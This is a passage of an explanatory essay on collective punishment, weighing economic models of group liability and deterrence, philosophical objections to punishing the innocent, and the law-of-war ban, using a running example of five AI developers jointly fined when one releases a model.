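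Suppose a theft is worth 10 to the thief, and the victim's clan demands 50 in compensation, which the thief's clan splits equally among its members. In a clan of four, the thief's share is 12.5, so he loses by stealing. In a clan of ten, his share is only 5, so he still gains. Likewise, another member who could prevent the theft at a personal cost of 8 would come out ahead by doing so in the smaller clan but not in the larger one.

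Wealth has a similar effect, because losing one cow matters less to a clan that owns fifty than to one that owns two. Parisi and Dari Mattiacci argue that as clans became larger and richer, their members policed each other less, and societies moved towards individual responsibility. They support this mainly with ancient legal and biblical texts, which show that the law changed but not that weaker policing caused the change.

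The effect of group size also depends on members splitting a fixed total fine. If a regulator instead fines each developer $60 million, adding a sixth developer does not reduce anyone's penalty, though each firm may still leave the monitoring to the others.

Ancient societies had other reasons for punishing groups, so the practice is not in itself evidence of mutual policing. Parisi and Dari Mattiacci think that holding clans liable without asking about fault also prevented feuds, since a trial over blame might have inflamed both sides. Accounts based on mutual monitoring fit only a small subset of Athenian cases, according to *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*.

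### When members unite against the authority

Members who face a shared penalty can protect themselves by making each other comply, but they can also unite against the authority. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn studied both responses. Miceli lists Heckathorn's 1990 model as one of the forerunners of his own.

Whether the developers police each other or fight the punishment depends largely on which costs less. Suppose they can prevent any release by watching each other, for $25 million per firm. They could instead challenge the $60 million fine in court, which would cost each firm $10 million and have an even chance of success. The challenge has an expected cost of 10 + 0.5 × 60 = $40 million per firm, so they are better off policing each other. If trade secrecy raised the cost of watching to $50 million per firm, they would go to court.

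Attitudes to the rule matter too. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of college students who encourage each other to drink despite the rules. It lists several factors that should decide whether peer pressure supports a rule or undermines it:

- how strong the sanctions are, and how strong people believe them to be;
- how much it costs each person to comply;
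- how costly and how effective it is to push others towards compliance or defiance.

The English villagers who sympathised with fugitives are a case where pressure from neighbours probably worked against the authorities.

Members may never start policing each other, even if they would benefit from it. Wang, Su and Wang (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation with joint liability*, modelled borrowers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Some default, some repay, and some both repay and pay to punish defaulters. The model compares a strict bank, which stops lending to the whole group after the first default, with a lenient bank that lends to everyone.

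In a large population where borrowers are only slightly more likely to copy successful peers than others, repayment prevails under the strict bank if the fine on defaulters is larger than the cost of punishing them. Under the lenient bank, the fine has to exceed that cost by more than four times the loan. With a loan of 1, a punishing cost of 0.3 and a fine of 2, repayment prevails under the strict bank but not under the lenient one, which would need a fine above 4.3.

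But in the version with an infinite population, universal default is also stable under the strict bank. If almost everyone defaults, the few who punish leave themselves worse off and change little. Borrowers in the model can also see who defaulted, so it shows how members might control a known offender but not how they would find an unknown one.

### Scapegoats, silence and carelessness

To escape a penalty, members need to give the authority a name, but it doesn't have to be the right one, so even the culprit can accuse someone else. Suppose that naming the guilty developer still brings $30 million in reprisals, while a small firm with few allies could inflict only $5 million. If each firm faces a $20 million penalty, naming the culprit doesn't pay, but falsely accusing the small firm saves $15 million. At $60 million each, naming either firm saves money, but the false accusation still saves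 more.

The discount for confessing has the same weakness. An innocent firm that expects nobody else to confess would save $10 million by falsely confessing and paying $50 million.

Members may also agree to keep quiet. Suppose the regulator offers no discount, fines a named culprit the full $100 million, and fines every firm $60 million if nobody talks. Silence then saves the culprit $40 million. If one other firm knows the truth, it would gain $30 million by informing, so the culprit can buy its silence for between $30 million and $40 million. If two firms know, buying off both costs at least $60 million, which is more than the culprit would save.

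Laffont and N'Guessan find that group lending stops being reliable if borrowers can pay each other to collude. This is a problem for the theory that shared punishment makes members police each other, because people who know each other well enough to monitor each other can probably also collude.

Dillbary adds that collective liability can make members less careful. Suppose a developer could prevent the $100 million loss by spending $30 million on security. It would buy the security if it had to pay for the whole loss, but not if the five firms split the loss equally, because it would then save only $20 million.

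Defenders of group penalties can reply that the authority should accept only information it can check. The merchant courts did this by applying collective liability where a default was relatively easy to prove. A lender could show the debt contract, which the borrower normally took back on repaying. Greif found no evidence that the courts used the system for disputes over how well an agent had done his job, which would have been much harder to settle. When two courts still disagreed, trade between their towns stopped for a time, so either side stood to lose trade by lying.

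The regulator can also exempt informers from the penalty and protect them from reprisals. If protection reduced the cost of informing from $30 million to $10 million, a firm would gain by naming the culprit even when it faced only a $20 million share of the loss, so overextraction would be unnecessary. But protection also makes false accusations less risky, so it helps only if the regulator can check informers' claims.

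If the regulator can, it could also buy the evidence with a reward of slightly more than $30 million, which would cover an unprotected informer's losses without threatening any innocent firm. The group threat saves the regulator that money if someone talks, but it costs the innocent firms $240 million if nobody does and the regulator carries out the threat.

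## The objection that punishing everyone removes the reason to abstain

People who expect to be punished whatever they do have little reason to obey the rule. A writer for Econlib, an economics website, recalls a Marine Corps gunnery sergeant whose punishments for underage drinking could also fall on marines who had followed the rules. The writer, then a lance corporal, reasoned that a marine who would probably be punished either way might as well have the drink, but this did not persuade the sergeant.

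Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, quotes Richard Posner's argument that more accurate verdicts deter crime better because they increase the returns to being innocent. These returns are the gain from abstaining, which is the difference between the punishment a person expects after offending and after obeying the law. If that gain is close to zero, even a severe penalty deters nobody.

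The same idea appears in writing about military threats. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, argued that the victim must know which behaviour will bring the pain and which will avert it, so a threat must come with a matching assurance. Pauly (2025), in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, adds that the steps a government takes to make its threats believable tend to undermine its assurances. If a regulator shows it will fine firms without proof, firms will believe the threat but may doubt that good behaviour will protect them.

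### How other suspects' offences shrink the gain

Miceli and Segerson avoid this problem by assuming a single potential offender, and Dillbary and Miceli set it aside.

Suppose instead that all *n* suspects can offend. Each of the others offends with probability *q*, independently of the rest. If anyone offends, the authority imposes a single sanction *s* on every suspect, however many offences there were.

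- A suspect who offends pays *s* for certain.
- A suspect who abstains escapes only if the other *n* − 1 suspects all abstain too, which has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected sanction is therefore *s* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹].
- The gain from abstaining is the difference between the two, *s*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With a fine of $100 million, the gain shrinks quickly as the group grows or its members become less trustworthy.

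| Suspects | Chance that each other suspect offends | Share of the fine that still deters | Expected fine after abstaining | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.66 | $34 million | $66 million |
| 5 | 30% | 0.24 | $76 million | $24 million |
| 20 | 10% | 0.14 | $86 million | $14 million |

Releasing the model is worth $40 million to a developer, so the fine deters only in the first row. With five developers, the fine stops working once each developer thinks the others are more than about 20% likely to offend.

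A larger fine can make up for some of the loss. It would have to exceed about $167 million in the second row and $296 million in the third. If no firm can pay more than $150 million, neither fine is possible.

### Two outcomes that sustain themselves

The developers' expectations of one another are self-fulfilling because all five make the same calculation. If each expects the others to abstain, releasing a model would bring it $40 million but cost it a $100 million fine, so all five abstain. If each expects the others to release a model, it expects to pay the fine anyway, so all five release one to collect the $40 million.

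Bolle (2021), in *Deterrence by Collective Punishment May Work against Criminals*, discusses a simple example of Levmore's in which an authority fines everyone in a group $20 if one member steals $10. He finds the same two outcomes: either everyone stays honest or everyone steals. He says the fine may work if the members can talk to each other, but concludes that a higher fine doesn't necessarily reduce stealing.

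Bolle's own model covers offences that also hurt the offenders' group if enough members commit them, such as overfishing. Once the penalty exceeds what an individual gains from offending, it becomes possible that everyone complies, but it remains possible at any penalty that everyone offends. He expects group punishment to work best when the individual gain is small compared with the damage to the group, as with dynamite fishing. Group punishment is less promising for the AI developers, because the damage falls on hospitals, not the developers.

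Chen, Sasaki and Perc (2015), in *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment*, reach a similar result in a model where people copy whatever works for others. They were thinking of Chinese nature reserves, where all households in a group pay the same fine if officials find illegal activity on their parcel. In one version of the model, groups of five share a common fund. Each member can contribute 1 unit, and the fund triples all contributions and divides the total equally among the five. A member who contributes gets back 0.6 units from that contribution, so withholding it gains 0.4 units.

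Officials inspect the group with some probability and, if anyone has withheld, fine every member 1 unit. After a fine, each contributor has a 50% chance of penalizing each withholder 1 more unit.

- If officials inspect 10% of the time, a lone withholder expects to lose 0.1 × 1 from the fine and 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 from the other members. The total of 0.3 is less than the 0.4 gained, so contributions die out.
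- If they inspect 50% of the time, the expected loss is 1.5, and a group in which everyone contributes stays that way.

But a group in which nobody contributes also stays that way, however large the fine and however frequent the inspections, because one person who starts contributing is still fined for what the others do. The threat may therefore preserve existing good behaviour but be unable to create it.

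### A separate sanction for every offence

The discount arises because the suspects pay nothing extra for further offences. It disappears if the regulator fines all five developers another $100 million for each release. A developer that expects two competitors to release models already faces fines of $200 million, and its own release would raise the total to $300 million. Abstaining saves the full $100 million whatever the others do, so expecting the others to offend no longer gives a developer a reason to offend too.

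Lando makes this argument about ordinary criminal trials. Someone who decides not to rob a bank may still go to prison for another person's robbery, but robbing the bank wouldn't remove that risk, so the risk doesn't affect the choice. Mistakes about whether an offence happened at all do reduce the benefit of obeying the law. If a speed camera sometimes gives high readings for drivers who aren't speeding, those drivers gain less from staying within the limit.

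Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, object that convicting the wrong person usually lets the real culprit go. In their example, a criminal has a 50% chance of paying a $50 fine, so the expected fine is $25. If mistakes of identity reduce the chance of correct conviction to 40%, the expected fine for one's own crime falls to $20. Their objection has less force against group punishment, because the culprit is punished along with everyone else. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, found no consensus among economists on whether wrongful convictions reduce deterrence.

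However, separate sanctions are not always possible. Three releases would cost each developer $300 million, and another fine won't deter a firm that has already paid all it can. Some penalties can't be repeated. Once Italy had banned Roma and Fiorentina fans from travelling for the rest of the season, it could not impose the same ban for another clash. Lando also points out that ten years in prison may not feel twice as bad as five.

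Counting offences doesn't help either if there is only one opportunity and someone else will take it. Lando imagines a mugger who worries that the police will blame him if he leaves a victim alone and another criminal robs the victim. Lando considers this a minor problem. With ten other possible suspects, a 50% chance that someone else commits the crime and a 10% chance of a wrongful conviction, he puts the mugger's risk of being punished for that crime at only 0.5%. But if the police punished every suspect, the risk would be 50%.

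Even where a separate sanction restores the gain from abstaining, offenders still ignore part of the harm they do. Obidzinski and Oytana (2019) argue that too many crimes occur because each one increases other people's risk of mistaken punishment, which the criminal has no reason to consider. A group fine makes that punishment certain, and each release costs the other four developers a total of $400 million.

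### When the authority weighs the evidence

An authority doesn't have to punish everyone automatically. In Baliga and colleagues' three-step game, a defender looks at the evidence after each apparent attack and retaliates only where it expects to benefit.

1. Chance gives at most one of several potential attackers an opportunity, and that attacker decides whether to strike.
2. The defender sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some computer code. The signal may point to the wrong attacker or appear when nobody attacked.
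3. The defender chooses which attackers to retaliate against, if any.

Attackers differ in how much they would benefit from an attack, and each knows only its own benefit. Retaliation lowers an attacker's payoff by 1 unit, so it attacks if its benefit is larger than the resulting increase in its probability of suffering retaliation. That increase is also its gain from abstaining. It is the sum, over all possible signals, of the change in the signal's probability caused by the attack times the probability of retaliation after that signal. For example, if an attack raises the probability of one signal from 0.1 to 0.7, and the defender retaliates half the time after that signal but never after any other, the increase is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The attacker then attacks only if its benefit is above 0.3.

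The defender receives a benefit *y*, between 0 and 1, from retaliating against a guilty attacker. If the target is innocent, the defender receives *y* − 1, which is a loss. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile only if the defender thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. A defender with a *y* of 0.3 has to be more than 70% sure that the target is guilty.

A defender whose *y* is always below one half therefore never retaliates against two suspects for one attack. To do so, it would have to believe that each was more than 50% likely to be the sole culprit, which is impossible. Each of the five developers is 20% likely to be guilty, so punishing them all is worthwhile to the regulator only if *y* is above 0.8. For *y* to be that high, the regulator would have to value punishment very highly or care little about punishing the wrong firm.

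Weighing the evidence also links the suspects' incentives. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation and attack more often. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Alexander Wolitzky, an economist who co-wrote the study, says that a country which always blames Russia and China leaves North Korea and Iran free to attack. The article suggests that singling out one of several firms polluting a river could encourage the rest to pollute more. An automatic fine on the whole group avoids this problem because no member can escape it by looking less guilty than another.

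The game, however, always has exactly one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. If every attacker became twice as active, each would look at least as suspicious as before and face at least as much retaliation. Attackers therefore can't protect themselves by all offending, as they can under a single group fine.

The model cannot settle the dispute about group fines, however, because at most one attacker has an opportunity at a time. An attacker that passes up its opportunity knows that nobody else will strike in that round, so only a false alarm can bring retaliation, and the discount from other suspects' offences never arises. Baliga and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that two independent attacks almost never happen at the same instant. They say the model still works with simultaneous attacks if each produces its own evidence and the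 consequences add up. That is much like a separate sanction for every offence, rather than a regulator's single fine for everything that happened during a year.

### Why ambiguous evidence can call for restraint

A defender that decides whether to retaliate only after an attack can no longer prevent it, so it ignores how its choice affects deterrence. A defender that can commit to a policy in advance takes that effect into account. Baliga and colleagues show that every attacker then strikes less often or equally often, and that the defender generally retaliates more after some signals but may retaliate less after others.

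One of their examples has a single attacker, which gets an opportunity to attack half the time. It gains either 1/4 or 1 from an attack, with equal probability. The defender sees nothing unusual, an ambiguous signal or a strong signal. The ambiguous signal appears a third of the time whether or not there was an attack. The strong signal appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time otherwise.

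| | Defender decides afterwards | Defender commits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after the ambiguous signal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Retaliation after the strong signal | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Attacker's risk if it attacks | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| Attacker's risk if it abstains | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Gain from abstaining | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Without commitment, the attacker takes every opportunity, since even the smaller benefit of 1/4 exceeds 1/6. With commitment, it attacks only when the benefit is 1, which halves the number of attacks. (The article gives the new attack probability as 1/4, but that is the probability before anyone knows whether an opportunity will arise. It is 1/2 for each opportunity.)

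The committed policy deters better because it reduces the risk of being punished after abstaining by more than it reduces the risk of being punished after attacking. Retaliating after the ambiguous signal added a sixth to both risks, so it did not deter attacks. Retaliating after such signals also becomes harder to justify as deterrence improves, because when attacks are rarer, a larger share of the signals are false alarms.

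The same reasoning explains why a single group fine is weak. The regulator knows only that somebody released a model. If the other four developers are likely to release one anyway, each developer will probably be fined whether or not it abstains, so the fine deters very little.

### Provocation and resistance

A group penalty also gives outsiders a reason to commit the offense. Suppose a sixth developer has secretly acquired the ability to build the model, so the regulator doesn't count it as a suspect. That developer could release a model anonymously and make its five competitors pay $500 million between them.

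Attackers already imitate each other. According to the US National Security Agency, Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things equal, countries are most attractive to imitate when they attack often and their attacks are easy to detect and identify. A group penalty makes imitation easier, because an impostor only has to make the offence look like the work of someone in the group.

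The people under threat may also unite against the authority, especially if they share a cause. In Bolle's model of resistance, success ends the punishment. Suppose each person who resists loses 20, resistance succeeds if at least three of five people join, and success is worth 50 to each of the five. Someone who expects exactly two others to resist gains 50 − 20 = 30 by joining. If the authority threatens everyone with a penalty of 60 for failed resistance, joining also avoids that penalty, so the gain rises to 90.

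Bolle concludes that such a threat never reduces resistance. This is too strong as a general claim, because someone who expects to resist alone would lose 80 by doing so, and universal compliance is always a possible outcome in his model. His conclusion depends on the rules he uses to predict which outcome people will reach. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas makes the related argument that, in civil wars, people whom an army attacks regardless of their behaviour may turn to its enemy for protection.

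### What defenders of group penalties can reply

Defenders can accept the objection and limit group penalties to small groups of suspects. If each developer has a 30% chance of offending, the gain from abstaining is $70 million with two developers, compared with $24 million with five. A small group may also find it easier to agree that everyone will abstain. But even two developers will both offend if each is sure that the other will.

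They can also insist on clear evidence that an offence occurred. Suppose the regulator detects every real release, and each of the other four developers has a 10% chance of offending. Without false alarms, the gain from abstaining is $66 million. If the regulator wrongly sees a release in 20% of cases where there was none, the gain falls to about $52 million. At 40% it falls to $39 million, and releasing the model becomes profitable. Baliga and colleagues likewise find that reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence in their model. In the standard theory, punishing innocent people weakens deterrence as much as acquitting guilty ones, although Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that the two effects differ when people dislike risk.

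The most effective reply is to exempt any suspect that proves its innocence. Suppose an innocent developer can do so 80% of the time and a guilty one never can. Even if all the other developers are certain to release models, a developer that abstains has only a 20% chance of paying the $100 million. Abstaining therefore cuts its expected penalty by $80 million, twice what the release would bring in, so universal offending is no longer stable. The exemption has this effect as long as innocent developers can clear themselves more than 40% of the time.

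The incentive to abstain weakens if guilty developers can clear themselves with false proof. If they could do so 30% of the time, the gain from abstaining when everyone else offends would fall to $50 million, and at 40% it would no longer exceed the $40 million from releasing the model. The regulator must also convince developers that it will honour the exemption when it is under pressure to punish someone. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, whether people believe such promises depends partly on a reputation for restraint, which a regulator that has already fined innocent firms may lack.

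Exemption works by making the penalty more like individual punishment. If all four innocent developers clear themselves, the regulator has found the culprit by elimination, and the innocent firms have paid for much of the investigation. But an AI developer may find it very difficult to prove its innocence, since it would have to show that no copy of its model ever left its control.

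## The objection that punishing the innocent is wrong, and its place in law

The four innocent developers could object that the regulator would be punishing them when they had done nothing wrong, even if the fine prevented every future release. Retributivists consider this objection decisive. The law of war also forbids an occupying army to punish a town for what one resident did, however well the punishment works.

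### Why retributivists reject it

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) describes the retributive view as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, whether or not their suffering does any good. Retributivists disagree about whether the state must punish everyone who deserves punishment, but they agree that it must not punish anyone else.

They argue that punishment differs from other burdens because it involves blame. A tax and a fine can take the same $100 million from a company, but a regulator that imposes a fine also blames the company. Blame requires that the company itself be at fault. The philosopher H. D. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, considered it especially certain that nobody can be ethically responsible for another person's conduct. A regulator that fines all five developers therefore blames four of them for something they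 did not do. It could avoid this by saying that it blames nobody and only wants the money, but then it would be sharing out a loss rather than punishing anyone.

The objection also draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. An authority that punishes an innocent man to frighten others uses his suffering as a warning, and nothing he did would justify this to him. The Israeli judge Mishael Cheshin similarly objected that demolishing an attacker's flat would also punish the woman and children who lived there, although they had done no wrong (quoted in Serralvo, 2022, *Concomitant Prohibitions*). In that case the authorities knew who the culprit was, but the innocent relatives had the same complaint as an innocent suspect.

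### From two suspects to two hundred

The objection is simplest when the authority knows that the person it punishes is innocent. When it punishes every plausible suspect, it doesn't know that any particular one is innocent. In the Michigan rape case, each of the identical twins was about 50% likely to be guilty. Both already had records of sexual assault, which may reduce public sympathy for them but doesn't show which one committed this rape.

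American courts and prosecutors usually let both suspects go when they cannot tell which one is guilty. Dillbary and Miceli cite a 1979 decision in which an Illinois appeal court reversed the convictions of twins over the shooting of two people because no witness could tell which twin had fired. They also quote a Michigan prosecutor who does not bring charges when either parent could have shaken a baby and nobody can tell which did, even though the child may still be in danger.

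A court that punished both twins would know that one of its two sentences was undeserved, even though someone could correctly say in its defense that it was not punishing anyone it knew to be innocent.

Ordinary criminal courts also punish people while knowing that some are probably innocent. If courts convict 200 unrelated defendants, each 99% likely to be guilty, they should expect two of them to be innocent, and there is an 87% chance that at least one is. If it were always wrong to punish people knowing this, no criminal court could operate. The twins' case differs because the court can honestly tell each twin only that he or his brother committed the crime, while it can tell each of the 200 defendants that the evidence shows he did.

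Even a high probability of guilt does not always justify a conviction. Suppose 199 of 200 protesters smashed windows while the other tried to stop them, and nobody can tell who that was. Each protester is 99.5% likely to be guilty, but a court that convicted all 200 would knowingly punish the person who tried to prevent the damage.

The number of suspects matters more to someone who weighs the harm than to someone who refuses any undeserved blame. Dillbary and Miceli open their article with two opposing maxims. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck reportedly thought it better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one guilty person to escape. Read literally, Blackstone's ratio forbids punishing every suspect even when there are only two, while Bismarck's permits it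 for up to 11.

| Suspects, one of them guilty | Chance that each is guilty | Innocent people punished | Acceptable to Bismarck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the twins) | 50% | 1 | Yes |
| 5 (the developers) | 20% | 4 | Yes |
| 200 (the crowd) | 0.5% | 199 | No |

To a strict retributivist, punishing every suspect is wrong even when there are only two, and reducing the penalty doesn't make it right. If the court gave each twin half the usual sentence because each was half as likely to be guilty as a conviction requires, the rapist would get too little punishment and his brother too much.

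Another problem is that authorities tend to define large suspect sets by easily visible traits. Dillbary and Miceli describe police detaining every Black person in a town because of an attack attributed to one. They argue that authorities often ignore or discount the harm such measures do to minorities, and that officials approve some of these measures even though they believe 99% of the people affected are innocent.

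### Framing an innocent man

Consequentialists judge a punishment by its results. The best known are utilitarians, who want to maximise everyone's welfare. Their critics object that this aim would sometimes justify punishing people known to be innocent. In an example by the philosopher E. F. Carritt, which Rawls discusses, a cruel crime has become common and the police can't catch any of the criminals. Officials could deter the crime by hanging an innocent man if everyone believed he was guilty.

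In H. J. McCloskey's better-known version, a sheriff can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man. McCloskey's *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* (1965) argues that a consistent utilitarian would have to accept unjust punishments, and that applying the theory to general rules instead of single acts doesn't help. The underlying difficulty, according to *Innocence Lost*, an article on theories of punishment, is that if punishment is only a necessary evil, a utilitarian cannot object to punishing the innocent when it does enough good.

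Rawls replies that Carritt never says who would decide to hang the man, or by what authority. He distinguishes a legislator, who may ask which penalties will benefit society, from a judge, who has to ask whether the defendant broke the law. To defend the hanging, a utilitarian would have to defend a permanent institution with the power to order it.

Rawls calls this imaginary institution "telishment". Senior judges, together with the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of legislators, may arrange the conviction of an innocent man when they think it would benefit society. They may do so only during a wave of similar crimes. Rawls then asks how such an institution would work in practice:

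- It would be hard to check whether the officials had stayed within their powers, since their work depends on deceiving the public.
- People would not know whether a convicted man was guilty, or whether to feel sorry for him.
- Everyone would have reason to fear becoming the next victim.

He compares punishment to a system of prices because penalties discourage people from committing crimes, as high prices discourage them from buying. Telishment would be like a shop where prices changed at random and customers learned them only after agreeing to buy. He concludes that a utilitarian would almost certainly reject telishment.

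This is a good reply to Carritt, but much of it does not apply to collective punishment, because a group fine can be public. Rawls says in a footnote that deliberately "punishing" the innocent always involves fraud. A regulator that admits it can't identify the culprit and fines all five developers deceives nobody. Binder and Smith argue in *Framed* that Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism rules out framing people because it rules out deceiving the public, but that argument doesn't apply to public group fines either.

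Two of Rawls's worries do apply here. Officials who draw up the list of suspects could add a firm they dislike. And a developer can't know in advance what abstaining will cost, because it may be fined for what the other four do. But a legislature could reduce both problems by letting a court decide who belongs on the list and by fining the group separately for each release. If the fine then did more good than harm, Rawls's argument would give no reason to reject it.

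McCloskey's would, because he thinks we must settle whether a punishment is just before asking whether it is useful. Some utilitarians answer that his examples are too fanciful to matter much. That answer is less convincing for collective punishment, which armies, courts and football authorities have used.

### Wrongful convictions as an accepted cost

Consequentialists can also point out that every criminal court convicts some innocent people. A legislature could prevent this entirely only by abolishing punishment. When it sets the standard of proof, it accepts some wrongful convictions to convict more criminals. On this view, group punishment accepts the same harm at a higher rate.

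Punishing every suspect harms innocent people at a far higher rate than courts do, though. If two of every 100 people convicted by a court are innocent, the court punishes about one innocent person for every 49 guilty ones. Fining all five developers punishes four innocent firms for one guilty one, which is nearly 200 times as many per culprit. A consequentialist might accept that rate for a small fine but not for prison.

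An innocent defendant also has more ways to escape punishment than an innocent developer under an automatic group fine. The defendant can win an acquittal by raising enough doubt about his guilt, and he can appeal if new evidence appears later. Doubt doesn't help the developer, because the regulator already thinks each developer is probably innocent. The regulator could narrow this gap by exempting firms that prove their innocence and refunding the other innocent firms if it later finds the culprit. An innocent firm would still lose the money permanently if it couldn't prove its innocence and the culprit was never found.

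### When membership might justify a burden

Defenders of group burdens can argue that members owe something because of their relationship to the group, without claiming that the innocent deserve punishment. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four kinds of group responsibility. In the first, the whole group is liable although only some members are at fault. In the second, every member has the same fault but only some cause harm, as with drunk drivers, some of whom happen to get home safely. In the third, all members contributed to the harm. In the fourth, the fault belongs to the group as a whole and not to its members individually.

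Punishing every suspect imposes the first kind of liability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* notes that this kind usually involves groups with strong solidarity, and that it conflicts with Western liberal ideas of individual responsibility. Five competing companies have little solidarity, so a defender needs some other reason for punishing them all.

One possible justification for fining innocent developers is that they agreed to it. A regulator could require every developer to accept the group fine as a condition of its licence. This would give developers fair warning, but a firm that needs the licence to stay in business has little choice. An innocent developer would then owe the money because it had promised to pay, much like someone who guarantees another person's loan, and the regulator would have no grounds to blame it.

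Members may also have benefited from the offence. If a company's sales team wins contracts through bribery, it seems fair to take the profits even from shareholders who knew nothing about it. But this justifies only taking back the benefit. The four innocent developers probably lost sales when a competitor gave away a powerful model, so on this argument they owe nothing.

A better argument is that members could have prevented the offence. Someone who could easily have stopped a crime and chose not to is partly at fault, so even a retributivist can accept some penalty. But the authority has to show that each person had the knowledge and the power to act, and most of the four hundred Roman slaves would have lacked one or both. If the authority can show this for every member, it can punish each of them for their own failure to act and doesn't need collective punishment.

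### Punishing an organisation as a whole

The remaining defence applies to organised groups such as states and companies, which can make decisions that none of their members would make alone. Koons (2026), in *The Justice of Punitive Wars*, illustrates this with an imaginary country, Freedonia, whose three ethnic groups each have one representative. Some foreign settlers are accused of flying a foreign flag. The representatives vote on three separate questions, and the government must carry out whatever follows from the answers.

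| Question | Blue | Violet | Green | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the settlers fly the flag? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is that treason? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is death the penalty for treason? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would this representative execute them? | No | No | No | No vote held |

The government executes the settlers although every representative would have opposed it. Koons concludes that Freedonia itself is responsible for the injustice, even if no single citizen is. He argues that other states can punish Freedonia without punishing its citizens, just as a court can punish a man without punishing his hands. They should take only what citizens enjoy as members of the state, such as public money, much as a baseball league can strip a cheating team of its titles.

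The comparison with a body is weak because citizens, unlike hands, have lives of their own. A family that depends on a public hospital may suffer badly when the state loses the money to run it. The political philosopher Avia Pasternak deals with this problem more directly by asking which citizens should share the cost. In her view, citizens who willingly take part in their state can owe a share even if they opposed the policy, but people whom a dictatorship rules by force generally do not.

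Neither argument justifies fining all five developers, because they are separate organisations that make their own decisions. They have no common leadership and never voted together on the release. At most, these arguments justify fining the guilty company even though many of its employees knew nothing about the release.

### Whether a company can be wronged

Fining an innocent company seems much less serious than jailing an innocent twin, because a company feels no pain and can't go to prison. But if a company can be guilty in its own right, as Koons's argument implies, it can also be innocent, and blaming it for a competitor's act is unjust. If only people can deserve punishment, the regulator has to justify the fine to the people who end up paying it.

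Shareholders usually pay first, because a fine reduces the value of their shares. They may include pension savers who have never heard of the model. A one-off fine gives the company little reason to raise its prices, since it could have done so before if that had been profitable. But a company that expects to pay regularly for its competitors' offences will treat the fines as a cost of staying in business, and it may charge customers more, hire fewer people or leave the market. A large company might pay a $100 million fine out of a few days' revenue, while the same fine might bankrupt a start-up, leaving its staff without jobs and its creditors unpaid.

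The law gives companies some protection against this. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, protects the property of companies as well as individuals. Still, the retributive objection has less force against a moderate fine on a company than against prison. Much of the harm from a fine is financial, and the regulator can repay the money if it later finds the culprit.

### The ban in the law of war

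Treaties prohibit collective punishment most clearly in wartime. Article 50 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which repeated a rule from 1899, forbids an occupying army to impose a general penalty on a population for acts of individuals "for which they cannot be regarded as jointly and severally responsible". Under this wording, an army could still claim that a town shared responsibility for an attack by passively letting it happen.

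Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids punishing anyone the convention protects for "an offence he or she has not personally committed". It also bans collective penalties and measures of intimidation. Opinio Juris' *A Short History of the War Crime of Collective Punishment* (2023) quotes a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that the ban covers penalties of any kind, not only court sentences.

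The two Additional Protocols of 1977 repeated the ban, and the second extended it to civil wars. The ICRC considers the ban binding even on states that have not ratified the protocols. The United States never ratified the second protocol, but its Defense Department's 2015 manual prohibits collective punishment in civil wars.

An occupying army can't excuse collective punishment by showing that it deters attacks. Serralvo compares this ban to the ban on torture, which applies even if torturing a prisoner would save lives. The states that negotiated the 1949 convention knew the rule would limit an occupying army's ability to protect itself, and they adopted it anyway. Serralvo also describes how Iraqi forces in occupied Kuwait destroyed the homes of suspected resistance members and executed their families. Iraq aimed to suppress the resistance, but observers still commonly regarded the killings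 as collective punishment.

Governments often describe such measures as security precautions. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) reports that the ICRC addressed this in a commentary published in 2025. *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (Just Security, 2026) explains that the commentary treats the purpose of a measure as decisive. Even a normally lawful step, such as withdrawing permits or suspending family visits to detainees, breaks the rule if its purpose is to punish a group, and the harm doesn't have to be severe. Evidence of that purpose can include statements by officials, or the measure continuing after the security reason for it has ended.

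Israel has long argued that it demolishes the family homes of attackers to deter others rather than to punish, and its Supreme Court has generally agreed. The commentary rejects deterrence as a justification for destroying property under occupation.

### Collective punishment as a war crime

A state can break the rule without any individual being guilty of a crime. Prosecutors at Nuremberg accused German leaders of imposing collective penalties, but the judges barely mentioned the charge. The tribunal for Rwanda had the power to try people for collective punishment but convicted nobody of it. The Special Court for Sierra Leone dealt with the crime in the most detail. Sierra Leone and the United Nations created that court in 2002, after a civil war.

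The main judgment on the definition is the Special Court for Sierra Leone's *Prosecutor v. Fofana* (2008). Moinina Fofana and Allieu Kondewa had belonged to a pro-government militia whose fighters, known as Kamajors, killed and robbed civilians. The trial judges convicted both men of collective punishment, among other crimes. In their view, it was enough for an accused person to have had reasonable knowledge that collective punishment was likely. The appeal judges required more:

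1. Someone must punish a group indiscriminately for acts or omissions for which some or none of its members may have been responsible.
2. That person must specifically intend to punish them collectively.

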